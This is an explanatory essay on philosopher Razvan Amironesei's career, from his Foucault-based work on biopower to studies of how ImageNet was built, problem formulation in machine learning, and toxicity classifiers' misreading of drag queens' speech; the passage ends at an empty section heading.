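# Razvan Amironesei: from philosophy to data ethics and AI evaluation

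## Philosophy, biopower and algorithms: the years to 2020

Razvan Amironesei is a philosopher who studies how people assemble the data used in machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples, and how they test the resulting AI applications. He began with a doctorate on biopower, a concept of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), and has since written mostly with co-authors. Since 2024 his work has centred on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

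### Training

The fullest account of Amironesei's education comes from Rachel Thomas, a mathematician who in 2020 directed a data ethics center at the University of San Francisco and welcomed him there as a fellow. In *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* (2020), she wrote that his master's research examined surveillance and privacy through a history of disciplinary technologies. The idea of disciplinary technologies comes from Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) and covers the methods that prisons, schools, barracks and workshops used to train people individually, such as timetables, drill, examinations and personal files.

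Foucault's best-known case is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see the guard, so each had to behave as if someone were always watching. On this account, surveillance changes how people act, even when no one is looking, as well as exposing what they would rather keep private. Miquel, in *From Power to Biopower*, links power in Foucault's book to normalisation, Foucault's term for ranking individuals against a norm and correcting those who fall short.

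Amironesei then took a doctorate in philosophy at Université Laval in Quebec City. The University of San Francisco's *Center for AI & Data Ethics* page lists Laval next to the year 2021. That is probably the year of the fellowship, not the degree, because Thomas had already introduced Amironesei as a PhD in June 2020.

The dissertation concerned the relationship between biopower and the concept of life. It also covered human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computing devices work together, and in particular "brain surveillance", on which Thomas gives no detail. The term usually refers to devices that record brain signals, and to what an employer, a company or a state might do with the recordings. These would understandably interest a reader of Foucault, because they might show a prisoner's attention or mood before the prisoner had done anything that Bentham's guard, who could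 watch only outward conduct, would see.

### Biopower, genealogy and problematization

Biopower is Foucault's name for power that manages the life of bodies and populations. He set out the idea in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he contrasted it with the older right of a sovereign to put subjects to death. He argued that from the seventeenth century on, European governments took a growing interest in keeping people alive, healthy and productive. They counted births, deaths and illnesses and tried to change these rates.

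Foucault gave a good example in a lecture in January 1978. When plague struck a town, officials confined people to their houses, inspected them street by street and told them when they could go out. To manage smallpox in the eighteenth century, officials needed to know how many people caught it, at what ages, how many of them died, and how likely inoculation was to kill the patient. They could then weigh the risk across the whole population and encourage or discourage inoculation, without having to command each inhabitant.

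A University of Helsinki page on Foucault distinguishes disciplinary power, which targets individual bodies, from biopower, which targets the population as a whole. Foucault separated the two less sharply, since his 1976 book treats discipline and the regulation of populations as the two poles of power over life.

Readers of Foucault disagree about what "life" means in this theory, and the question bears directly on the subject of Amironesei's dissertation. On one reading, life is only what this kind of power administers, the fevers and birth rates that doctors and statisticians record. On another, life is also a source of resistance, since Foucault wrote that it constantly escapes the techniques that govern it. The two readings lead to different politics. If medicine and statistics produce the idea of life that governments act on, nobody can appeal to "life itself" against them, whereas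 people have at least some basis for objecting if something in living beings exceeds what officials can measure.

Foucault took the word "genealogy" from Friedrich Nietzsche and used it for histories showing that things people now take for granted came out of contingent choices and relations of power. His main example is the prison. *Discipline and Punish* opens with the public torture and execution of Robert-François Damiens in Paris in 1757, then quotes the daily timetable of a house for young prisoners from about eighty years later. Foucault explained the change by the spread of disciplinary methods that armies, schools and workshops already used, where the familiar explanation is that punishment became more humane. He pointed out that the reformers of the late eighteenth century had mostly wanted other penalties, fitted to each crime, and that many of them thought poorly of imprisonment,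 yet within a few decades it was the standard punishment. If he was right, prison was never the obvious answer to crime, and people who think it is have forgotten how it came about.

Philosophers have long asked what a history of this kind can prove, since a practice with a shabby origin may still be worth keeping. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1981 that Foucault described modern power very well but gave no standard for telling its acceptable forms from its unacceptable ones, while writing as though some forms were plainly bad. The same objection applies to any genealogy. Learning that a way of sorting people arose by accident is a reason to re-examine it, but changing it requires a separate argument.

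One reply draws on problematization, the process by which something comes to be treated as a problem to think about and act on. In the second volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1984), Foucault asked why free men in classical Athens worried so much about their love affairs with boys. Law and custom allowed these affairs, so a prohibition cannot explain the worry. He answered that the affairs became a problem because the boy would one day be a citizen and the equal of the man who courted him, and Athenians thought a future citizen could not decently play the passive part. Later scholars have applied the concept to other subjects. In a paper introduced in the *Editorial* of *Foucault Studies* no. 31, Martin Bernales traced how the Catholic doctrine of charity in eighteenth-century Spain turned into a new problematization of poverty, which helps explain the rise of the modern Spanish state.

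Colin Koopman, a philosopher at the University of Oregon, argued in *Genealogy as Critique* (2013) that Foucault's genealogies are meant to bring a problem into view and show the conditions that produced it, without passing judgment on it. That answers Fraser only in part, because somebody must still decide what to do about the problem. But it makes genealogy a reasonable tool for work with engineers, who can revisit an early decision once they know someone made it.

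### Algorithms and politics in San Diego

By June 2020 Amironesei had spent about eight years with the University of California, San Diego, most recently as a visiting scholar in the Department of Philosophy. Thomas lists "Ethics and Healthcare", "The Ethics of Human Cloning" and "Politics, Power, Violence" among the courses he had taught. In April 2018, according to UC San Diego's *Events 2017-2018*, he and the French philosopher Marcel Hénaff also gave a public talk on *Confessions of the Flesh*, the fourth volume of Foucault's *The History of Sexuality*. The book had come out in French that February, more than thirty years after Foucault's death.

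Amironesei also turned to algorithms while at San Diego. He applied for and won three grants, which he spent on events about the ethics and politics of algorithms at the San Diego, Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses. He also chaired a faculty research group on algorithms and politics with members from several campuses. This may be the group behind UC San Diego's *Algorithmic Governmentalities*, an undated programme that lists Amironesei among its faculty and Babak Rahimi, of the Department of Literature, as its liaison. The *Algorithmic Governmentalities* group also included Hénaff, Lilly Irani of the Department of Communication and the computer scientist Julian McAuley. "Governmentality" is Foucault's word for how authorities and experts steer people's conduct.

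The programme starts from Foucault's work on biopower and security and then tries to go beyond it. Its examples include Facebook's algorithms in a presidential election, China's social credit score and the Los Angeles police department's crime-forecasting software. In each, the group saw a new relation between life and government that existing concepts did not describe well. The group also claimed that "information is alive; it is a substance that behaves," using "alive" in a loose sense. It defined "life systems" as the product of biological, technological, political and ethical relations, much more than as a property that organisms have on their own. On that definition, a credit score that changes with a person's behaviour, and changes the behaviour in turn, belongs to a living system. The claim is hard to accept literally, since data do not grow, feed or die, and the group did not settle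 whether "alive" adds anything to "responsive."

The group's argument about surveillance is more useful. It called surveillance the wrong metaphor for power over data and preferred hunting. A panopticon works only if the people being watched know that they are in prison, whereas a hunter follows tracks that the animal did not mean to leave. Much commercial data collection is more like hunting, since people rarely notice it and so have no reason to change their behavior. But the group overstated the contrast, because some people do change their behavior when they learn that someone may be tracking them, as Bentham would have predicted. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

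The programme is a collective text, so nobody can tell which of its ideas were Amironesei's. They differ somewhat from the master's research, which had approached surveillance through discipline. The group described its focus as "primarily conceptual and theoretical" and planned an edited book and external grant applications.

A one-day symposium, "Technoscience and Political Algorithms", followed on 8 March 2019. UC San Diego's *Events* for that year lists Rahimi as organiser and says he and Amironesei introduced the day. The keynote speakers were the philosophers of technology Don Ihde and Andrew Feenberg. In the afternoon, Amironesei spoke on a panel called "Algorithmic Cultures and Power" with Koopman, who that year published *How We Became Our Data*, a genealogy of the records and forms institutions use to identify people. Olivier Clain of Université Laval joined the round table. The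 University of California's Humanities Research Institute was one of the sponsors. UCHRI (2018) announced that some of its grants for 2018–19 went to multicampus working groups of faculty and graduate students, but Thomas does not name the funders of Amironesei's three grants.

Around this time, Amironesei described his research as about the ethical and political side of algorithms, and named fairness and privacy as the two concepts he was working on. The description appeared in his profile, under the name razvan1, on the discussion forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning free online. His interest in privacy went back to his master's degree, but fairness was newer to his work. Computer scientists were already using the term for their own research on whether a system's errors and benefits fall evenly on different groups of people.

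### The Center for Applied Data Ethics

Thomas, who had co-founded fast.ai, launched the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco in 2019 in response to harms already under way. Companies were selling police forces facial recognition that made far more errors on Black women, YouTube's recommendations were promoting conspiracy theories, and firms were gathering photographs of millions of people, often without their knowledge. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of craigslist's founder, paid for the first year. The center ran seminars, courses and a workshop on technology policy, and declined to write another set of AI ethics principles. It became the Center for AI & Data Ethics in 2023.

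It also offered year-long, full-time research fellowships and preferred work with a direct practical effect. Amironesei's San Diego group, by contrast, had described itself as mainly theoretical. The other two fellows in the first cohort of 2020 were Ali Alkhatib, who had trained in computer science and anthropology, and Nana Young, a bioethicist interested in the harm new technologies do to vulnerable people.

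Amironesei's main project there was about datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train or test machine learning models. A simple one is MNIST, which Yann LeCun and colleagues put together in the 1990s from images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. When researchers run their models on the same test images and compare the share that each gets right, the dataset and the score together form a benchmark. NIST had collected some of the digits from US Census Bureau employees, intended for training, and others from high school students, intended for testing. The employees wrote more neatly, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups, a decision that the final score doesn't reveal.

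Many datasets also depend on annotation, in which people called annotators label or rate examples. Annotators would rarely disagree about a handwritten 7, but they may well disagree about whether a face looks angry. Companies often recruit them through online platforms that pay by the task, and Alkhatib had co-written a paper that compared such work with the history of piecework.

Thomas describes two lines of research for Amironesei's fellowship. One was "the genealogy of datasets", in collaboration with researchers at Google. Its aim was to show how algorithmic bias arises and how it relates to harm, treating this as a historical, ethical and technical problem. An engineer working on facial recognition might count how few Black women appear in the training photographs and add more. A genealogist would also ask who chose the photographs, for what purpose, and why nobody at the time thought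 the gap worth mentioning. The other line of research concerned privacy in the handling of data related to human rights, and cybersecurity in the technology industry.

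## The history of machine learning datasets: work with Denton and Hanna, 2020 to 2021

When Amironesei began working with researchers at Google in 2020, most critics of machine learning datasets examined their contents, looking for groups of people with too few examples and for examples with wrong or insulting labels. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the results. Face datasets had far fewer darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned ones, pictures of everyday objects came overwhelmingly from Western countries, and a standard collection of English text had strikingly few female pronouns.

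Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported one of the most alarming audits in *Large Datasets*. They ran software over part of ImageNet, the best-known image dataset, to estimate age, gender and nudity, and then checked pictures by hand. They found pornography, photographs taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach pictures. Using reverse image search, they could easily identify people in such pictures, most of them women. They also found a racial slur among the categories in another dataset, Tiny Images, and its curators withdrew the whole dataset.

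An audit of this kind can get results quickly, but it starts from the finished dataset. Amironesei's group asked how datasets came to be the way they were. Its other members were Remi Denton (who signed these papers as Emily Denton), the sociologist Alex Hanna, Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole, all at Google. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman joined them for the first paper. The group was inspired by *Excavating AI* (2019), in which the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's categories for people and found labels such as "bad person" and "drug addict".

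### *Bringing the People Back In*

Denton, Hanna and colleagues presented the plan in *Bringing the People Back In* at a machine learning workshop in July 2020. They treated datasets as infrastructure, which other work depends on and people stop noticing while it functions. A training dataset determines what a model can learn and which categories it can assign. A benchmark determines what researchers count as progress. Researchers also use popular datasets as stand-ins for a messier reality because they are cheap and readily available, much as geneticists use fruit flies. Researchers who move to companies take with them the methods they learned on public datasets.

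The paper set out four research questions. To find out how developers describe and justify their decisions, the group planned to read datasets and their accompanying papers as texts, using both a fixed scheme and themes that emerged from the reading. It had already begun this work on a mixed set of computer vision datasets. To learn what circumstances produced a benchmark, it planned to study a handful in depth and interview the people who had designed or worked on them. The paper compares such datasets with HeLa cells, which a biologist took without consent from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, before she died in 1951.

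The group also wanted to know how a benchmark becomes the standard in its field. Even a good result needs supporters who answer sceptics and recruit allies before a field accepts it. To study this process, the group proposed tracing citations, ties between institutions and changes in research practice. The remaining question was how people collect and label data today. Many of their decisions leave no written record, so the researchers planned to observe work at computer science centres such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

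Denton and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to contest a dataset's design. They argued that showing people the inside of a system achieves little if those people cannot change it. They also wanted developers to answer a list of questions before gathering any data. They were wary of the usual practice of filling gaps in a dataset by collecting more data about the missing groups, because many such groups already live under heavy surveillance.

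Members of the group later pursued parts of the plan separately. Denton and Hanna, with Bernard Koch and Jacob Foster, addressed the question of authority in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses recorded on the website Papers with Code. Hanna (2023) presented both that study and the group's work on ImageNet in a talk.

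### *Lines of Sight*

In December 2020 the group, now without Scheuerman, presented its argument to a wider public in the technology magazine *Logic*. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her at 38 miles an hour. The car's sensors had detected an object six seconds earlier. The software switched between several labels for her, including "bicycle", "vehicle" and "other", and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

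The essay uses the case to explain how a system can score well on a test and still fail in situations the test rarely or never includes. A cat detector given only images of indoor cats may miss a cat in a yard, and a driving system may pass a test with hardly any jaywalkers but fail when it encounters one.

Herzberg's death illustrates this point but doesn't prove it. The essay has no evidence of what was in Uber's test data, and says only that the company most likely used several internal benchmarks. The US National Transportation Safety Board's finding about jaywalkers concerns the design of the software, which more pictures of pedestrians might not have changed. In its final report in 2019, the board gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road, and also faulted Uber's safety procedures.

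The essay then turns to ImageNet. It argues that AI's reliance on enormous amounts of data is "just one possible path among many", and that datasets "could, in fact, be otherwise". It ends with questions to ask about any dataset, such as who collected it and why, whether the people in it know they are in it and can opt out, and whether the annotators received fair pay.

### How ImageNet came about

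The group's main study, *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in September 2021, with Denton, Hanna and Amironesei as equal contributors. The group chose ImageNet for its influence on the whole field, and praised its creators for documenting their work more openly than most.

They argued that researchers who use a dataset every day forget that somebody made choices in building it, and that writing its genealogy can remind them. Crawford and Paglen, who called their own project an archaeology, had looked for the assumptions hidden in labels. The genealogy also covers what made the dataset possible, such as research funding, academic publishing and new platforms for hiring workers, and the roles these gave to different people. Unlike Foucault's genealogies, it has an openly ethical purpose, since the group hoped it would lead to technical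 standards that others could contest.

The group used fifteen texts as evidence. Ten are papers, talks and slides by ImageNet's creators, or reporting about them, and five are later works by others. The group read them using critical discourse analysis, a method of examining what a text states, what it takes for granted, and whose interests its wording serves.

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worked on methods that learn from a few examples, because images were scarce online and digital cameras were expensive. Instead of continuing to refine these methods, she set out at Princeton in 2007 to build ImageNet, a dataset far larger than the existing ones. Its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories, whereas ImageNet reached about 14 million images in some 20,000 categories. Senior colleagues advised her against the project, and her applications for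 federal funding failed.

Li took ImageNet's categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database from the 1980s that arranges English words in a tree, with "chair" under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". The linguist Christiane Fellbaum had told her of an abandoned plan to find one picture for every WordNet concept. Li's team could have drawn up its own list of things that a photograph can show. Because it used WordNet, which covers the language as people use it, ImageNet's categories included insults. According to Prabhu and Birhane, ImageNet's team later concluded that only 158 of the dataset's 2,832 categories for people should remain.

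WordNet also caused problems in ImageNet's harmless categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires, was full of pictures of ordinary sunglasses. "Tiger cat" is supposed to mean a striped domestic cat, but the pictures include South American wild cats and tigers.

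ImageNet's images came from search engines and photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. Li later described writing scripts that changed internet addresses to get past the sites' defences against mass copying. The alternative was to ask people for photographs or pay for them. Andrei Barbu and colleagues had crowdworkers photograph objects in their homes for ObjectNet (2019), a much smaller test set, but doing this at ImageNet's scale would have cost far more and taken far longer. Copying from the web also meant that the images reflected what people post there, so trout appear mostly as fishing trophies and lobsters mostly as food.

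The team estimated that only about 10% of the search results showed the right thing, so someone had to check them. Li first hired undergraduates, until her collaborator Jia Deng calculated that they would need 19 years. The team then considered using an algorithm for part of the sorting, but decided that the algorithms of the time would limit the quality of the labels. It settled on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, where about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the results.

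These annotators saw a picture with a definition of an object and a link to Wikipedia, and said whether the picture showed that object. Disagreements were settled by majority vote. Li's team could have asked them to name what they saw, or to choose among several labels. Kisel and colleagues trace some of ImageNet's errors to the yes-or-no question, because an annotator shown a tiger under the heading "tiger cat" couldn't suggest "tiger" instead. A newer model they ran on the "tiger cat" training images classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers.

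Paullada and colleagues describe how Benjamin Recht and others tried to rebuild ImageNet by following the original steps. The resulting datasets differed greatly depending on how many annotators had to agree.

Few researchers were interested in ImageNet at first, although Li's team handed out keychains and pens at a conference. In 2010 the team started a yearly contest using one thousand of ImageNet's categories. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a neural network of 60 million parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

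The contest ranked entries by accuracy, though it could also have rewarded methods that needed less data or computing power. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argued that the 2012 result drew researchers both to neural networks and to the kind of test on which they do best, where data and computing power are plentiful. In their view, this favours a few rich institutions and does some harm to privacy and the environment.

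*ImageNot* (2024) later trained the best-known ImageNet model designs on a new dataset that was as large as ImageNet but very different in other ways. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, so WordNet's oddities and the particular photographs probably had little to do with which methods won. Because the new dataset was just as big, the experiment cannot rule out that size decided the outcome, as Dotan and Milli's argument would suggest.

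### More data, one way of seeing, invisible workers

The ImageNet article found that after 2012 researchers came to treat more data as good in itself. Several papers borrowed the phrase "unreasonable effectiveness" to describe the benefits of more data. Google researchers assembled an internal dataset of 300 million images, and researchers in other fields wanted their own equivalent of ImageNet. MusicNet, for example, has 330 classical recordings with more than a million annotations marking when each note sounds.

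People applied the same reasoning to fairness. In 2020 a model for sharpening blurred faces turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data, while Timnit Gebru of Google pointed to wider criticism of how people use such systems. The group argued that if more data is always the cure, only companies that already hold huge amounts of it can make AI fair. Collecting more data may also wrong the people it should help. Hanna and colleagues cite IBM, which tried to make its face data more diverse by taking images from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

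The article calls the drive for data an ideology, which is only partly fair. As it acknowledges, deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, needs a great deal of data to work at all, so researchers had a practical reason to want more. Its argument about fairness is much stronger, because no number of pictures can settle whether the police should use face recognition.

The group's second finding was that ImageNet's creators, in describing search results as 10% accurate, assumed that each picture had a correct label whoever was looking. In a 2012 talk, Li said that small children recognise thousands of kinds of object without being taught. She also described an experiment in which people could say what was in a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and got a laugh by saying that the student whose answer she showed was "not special". The group objected that what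 people see, and what they call it, depends on their lives and on the situation. It compared ImageNet to what the philosopher Donna Haraway called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere.

This objection matters a great deal for a category like "bad person", which no photograph can show, but hardly at all for "banana". Many categories fall in between. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally use to score models. They trained seven annotators and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them to answer questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed objects from none. Their experience supports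 the group's view that labelling involves interpretation, but it also limits that view, because they could only judge so many labels wrong if many pictures had a right answer.

The third finding concerns the labour of the Mechanical Turk workers, whom Li called a "godsend". ImageNet's creators did not name or describe them, or disclose their pay. A slide from 2010 included a cartoon prisoner and the question of whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners". In response, the slides presented figures showing that most workers also had full-time jobs and earned under $100 a week on the platform.

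The group connected this silence to the theory of vision. If everyone sees the same thing in a picture, one annotator is as good as another, and there is no reason to record who they were. This is the article's best argument, because it explains how an idea about perception could make a way of hiring people seem natural. But the article's evidence is one-sided. The group included no texts by annotators, mainly because few exist, and annotators were bound to seem voiceless in documents by other people. We can therefore learn from the article how researchers talked about the work, but very little about what doing it was like.

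### Whether the history shows harm

Like Foucault's history of the prison, a history of ImageNet can show only that things could have been different. To show harm, one must also establish what a choice led to and whether the alternative would have been better. Amironesei and his co-authors partly conceded this in the ImageNet article, writing that their main aim was not to question whether ImageNet was a legitimate object of research and use. Yet they also called its approach to vision, at worst, "a formula for a significant failure" in social and ethical terms, which fifteen texts cannot establish.

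ImageNet's insulting labels come closest to linking a dataset's history with its harms. In 2019 Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, an app trained on the dataset's categories for people, and it labelled the journalist Julia Carrie Wong with an ethnic slur. Five days later, ImageNet's creators removed about half of the dataset's images of people. The slur can be traced from WordNet to Wong's photograph, but it would have been just as insulting without that history. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) argued that a dataset should not sort people into fixed identities by their appearance, wherever the categories come from.

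Knowing the origin of a problem helps people find it in other datasets. Tencent ML-Images, another large dataset, also relied on WordNet, and Prabhu and Birhane found that it included at least 315 categories that ImageNet's own team had judged impossible to show in a picture.

A history can also recover things that left no trace in the images, including the 19 years of undergraduate labour, the rejected algorithm and the missing record of pay. An audit finds things that the creators never knew or never mentioned. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that in the set used for scoring, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires and every "canoe" picture shows a kayak.

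The two methods work best together, when researchers find a choice in a dataset's history and measure its effect. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt compared ImageNet with a dataset whose pictures were chosen by caption alone. They concluded that ImageNet's pictures look stereotyped because its makers chose them by sight.

### Criticism and later work

Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, argued that Crawford and Paglen's related work lumped together datasets with very different origins, purposes and terms of consent. Amironesei's group mostly avoids this problem by studying one dataset through its own documents, but the same criticism could apply where the group extends its findings to large computer vision datasets in general.

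Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, criticised the whole field for condemning systems on the basis of single outputs and for assuming a simple causal chain from algorithm to harm. *Lines of Sight* is open to both criticisms, since its examples are a single car crash and an app whose output insulted a journalist. The ImageNet article is less open to them because it does not rely on any model's output. Offert and Dhaliwal also observe that every new AI model builds on the parts and conventions of earlier ones, which is a good reason to write histories.

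Orr and Crawford (2024) carried out interviews of the kind the 2020 paper had called for. For *The social construction of datasets*, they spoke to 18 dataset creators, though ImageNet was not among the datasets discussed. The interviews confirm how much money and deadlines shape data. A creator of a dataset on assembling IKEA furniture had wanted to include more women but kept the mostly male recordings for lack of time and budget. The interviews also suggest that creators are less naive than the ImageNet article implies, as when one described a dataset of Amazon reviews as "just this big noisy mess".

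In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) also took ImageNet as a case, but asked what must be true for its scores to support a conclusion. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for the added assumptions, and I for the conclusion. To draw the modest conclusion that a model will do about as well on new images of the same kind, it is enough to assume that the test images played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one source, and are numerous. To conclude that computers are getting better at classifying images in general, one must also assume that results on ImageNet carry over to other datasets and that its task is representative of image classification as a whole.

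On this approach, a choice made in 2007 matters only if it undermines one of the assumptions. The 34 pictures of one planetarium do, because they are hardly independent draws. The matching rankings in *ImageNot* support the claim that results carry over, at least for comparing models. This approach is more exact than a genealogy, but it leaves out consent and pay, which do not affect whether a score is valid. Relabelling also leaves gaps, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does nothing about ImageNet's offensive categories or where its images came from.

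## Problem formulation and offensive speech: Google and after, 2021 to 2023

In September 2021, the month the ImageNet article appeared, Amironesei, Denton and Hanna also published a four-page essay on deciding what a system should do, an earlier step in building it. Amironesei was by then a visiting researcher with Google's Ethical AI team and was studying how speech comes to count as offensive. Papers from June and July 2022 list him at Google Research, and one from July 2023 lists him as unaffiliated.

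### Making a problem before solving it

Before engineers can train a model, they have to turn a vague goal into a task and a measure the model can optimise. Researchers call this step problem formulation. A news site that wants to show readers articles they will value might instead show articles they are likely to click, because clicks are easy to count. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who did six months of fieldwork with a company's data scientists, argued in 2019 that the fairness of a system can depend on such choices.

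*Notes on Problem Formulation in Machine Learning* (Amironesei, Denton and Hanna, 2021) opens with two quotations. Aristotle compared people who start an inquiry without setting out its difficulties to travellers who do not know where they are going. Mark Zuckerberg told Harvard students in December 2005 that people are often too careful, and that it is more useful to "make things happen and then apologize later". The essay concludes that an "ethos of speed" has replaced an older habit of problematization, Foucault's term for how people come to treat something as a problem. Two quotations some 2,300 years apart can't establish such a change, especially since Aristotle was writing about puzzles in metaphysics, not products to be launched.

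The essay's main claim, which does not depend on this history, is that making a problem comes before solving it, because a team cannot judge a solution until it has settled what would count as one. Amironesei and colleagues contrasted this with "solutionism", which takes the problem as given and looks only for a way to get rid of it. They added that solutions create new problems, so a team should keep asking whether its measure suits the people it affects. Here they drew on Hannah Arendt's lectures on Kant and her idea of reflective judgment, the ability to judge a particular case without simply applying a general rule.

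Training a machine learning model requires a goal, so the claim that a goal must come before a solution is close to a truism in the field. The essay is less clear about how far to take this claim. It calls problem-making "worthy in its own right" but also warns against treating problems for their own sake.

It proposes three remedies. Teams should record how each of their metrics arose and how it affected particular groups of people. They should commit to several ethical aims, such as inclusion, and accept public scrutiny, because no metric is neutral. They should also let experts and the people affected contest a problem formulation before anyone builds the system. Amironesei and colleagues saw a risk that a company might use this last remedy to absorb objections without giving vulnerable people more power.

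### The LinkedIn example

The essay's only worked example comes from TWIML AI's *Problem Formulation for Machine Learning with Romer Rosales*, a 2018 podcast interview with LinkedIn's director of AI. LinkedIn wanted its members to use the site more, so it sent them frequent emails about people they could connect with and judged the emails by how often members clicked. After many members reacted badly, the team cut back on the emails and set a new goal, "valuable engagement" over a longer period, which meant balancing several measures that could conflict.

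In simplified terms that are not LinkedIn's own, the team went from maximising E, the engagement that emails produced, to maximising something like E − λC, where C is the amount of negative feedback and λ is the weight the team gives it. Someone still has to choose λ, and a company could base that choice on what members deserve or on how much annoyance they will tolerate before leaving.

The example supports the point that a team can optimise the wrong thing very well, but it lends little support to the essay's larger claims. The new goal still serves engagement, though over a longer period, and Amironesei and colleagues give no evidence for their suggestion that it led to "practices of inclusion". LinkedIn also found its mistake by sending the emails and watching the results, which is closer to Zuckerberg's advice than to Aristotle's. Members could object only afterwards, and the company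 used their objections to tune its system, which is the kind of absorption the essay warns about.

The essay mentions a better example, from health care, only in passing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it predicted costs accurately. The developers had to predict something other than costs, because better cost predictions would not have fixed the problem.

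### Drag queens and Cynics

Toxicity is also a formulated problem. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. To build a classifier, developers collect comments, pay annotators to rate them using a definition like this, and train a model to predict the ratings. The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and a platform can hide comments above some threshold or send them to a moderator. Many platforms have used Perspective, a classifier that Jigsaw built and is now retiring.

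Annotators and models usually see each comment by itself. If most of the training comments that contain a slur are abusive, the model learns to give a high toxicity score to almost anything that contains it. Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that Perspective rated tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by white supremacists. One of the drag queens, Darienne Lake, had tweeted "So proud of this bitch" to congratulate a friend on appearing on *American Idol*.

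Later measurements are consistent with this. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduced a dataset of queer slang, reports that Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested the classifier Detoxify on reclaimed slurs. Detoxify's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for speech by outsiders but only 0.25 for speech by members of the group the slurs target.

In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (2022), Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues argued that such errors come from treating offensiveness as a property of words. Mark Díaz of Google Research and Amironesei contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind. They proposed a relational view, in which offensiveness depends on who produces the words, who receives them, who else sees them and whom they target. Lake's friend would take the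 tweet as praise, but an annotator, who is almost always a stranger, might be offended.

Linguists call this kind of teasing mock impoliteness. Sean McKinnon, who studied drag queens' conversations backstage, described it as a way of "building a thick skin" against the insults they expect from outsiders. Díaz and colleagues stressed that it works only if both people recognise it as joking and agree to take part. A newcomer to drag may think a joke is meant to hurt.

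The paper uses the case of two homophobes who bond by trading slurs about gay people to show that recognition and consent are not enough to make such language acceptable. Díaz and colleagues therefore also asked how the language affects the people in the conversation and the groups it names. They would allow offensive language where there is a "verifiable absence of harm". A platform that sees only text would find this standard very hard to meet, because it would have to find out how everyone who saw the message reacted.

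They also criticised the definition of toxicity, which was based on whether people leave a discussion. People who face abuse every day may stay in a discussion that hurts them, so this measure can miss the harm. The definition suits companies that want to keep users on their sites, much as LinkedIn's click counts did.

The paper's "cynic perspective" compares drag queens with the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who rejected social convention in favour of a simple life close to nature. The best known, Diogenes, rolled in hot sand in summer and embraced snow-covered statues in winter to get used to hardship. The Cynics also used insults to make people question customs they had never thought about. Díaz and colleagues took from them the ideas that offensive speech can criticise society from a position of weakness and that people can train themselves to bear hostility. Amironesei already knew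 Foucault's work on the Cynics well. The paper cites Foucault's last lecture course, given in 1984, much of which was about them.

The comparison shows that offensive speech with a serious purpose has a long history, but drag queens resemble the Cynics only loosely. One difference, acknowledged in the paper, is that the Cynics wanted to promote a way of life, whereas drag queens want solidarity and survival. A bigger difference is that Diogenes insulted strangers who had not agreed to it, so much of what he said would fail the paper's own test of mutual consent.

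### Relationality and style

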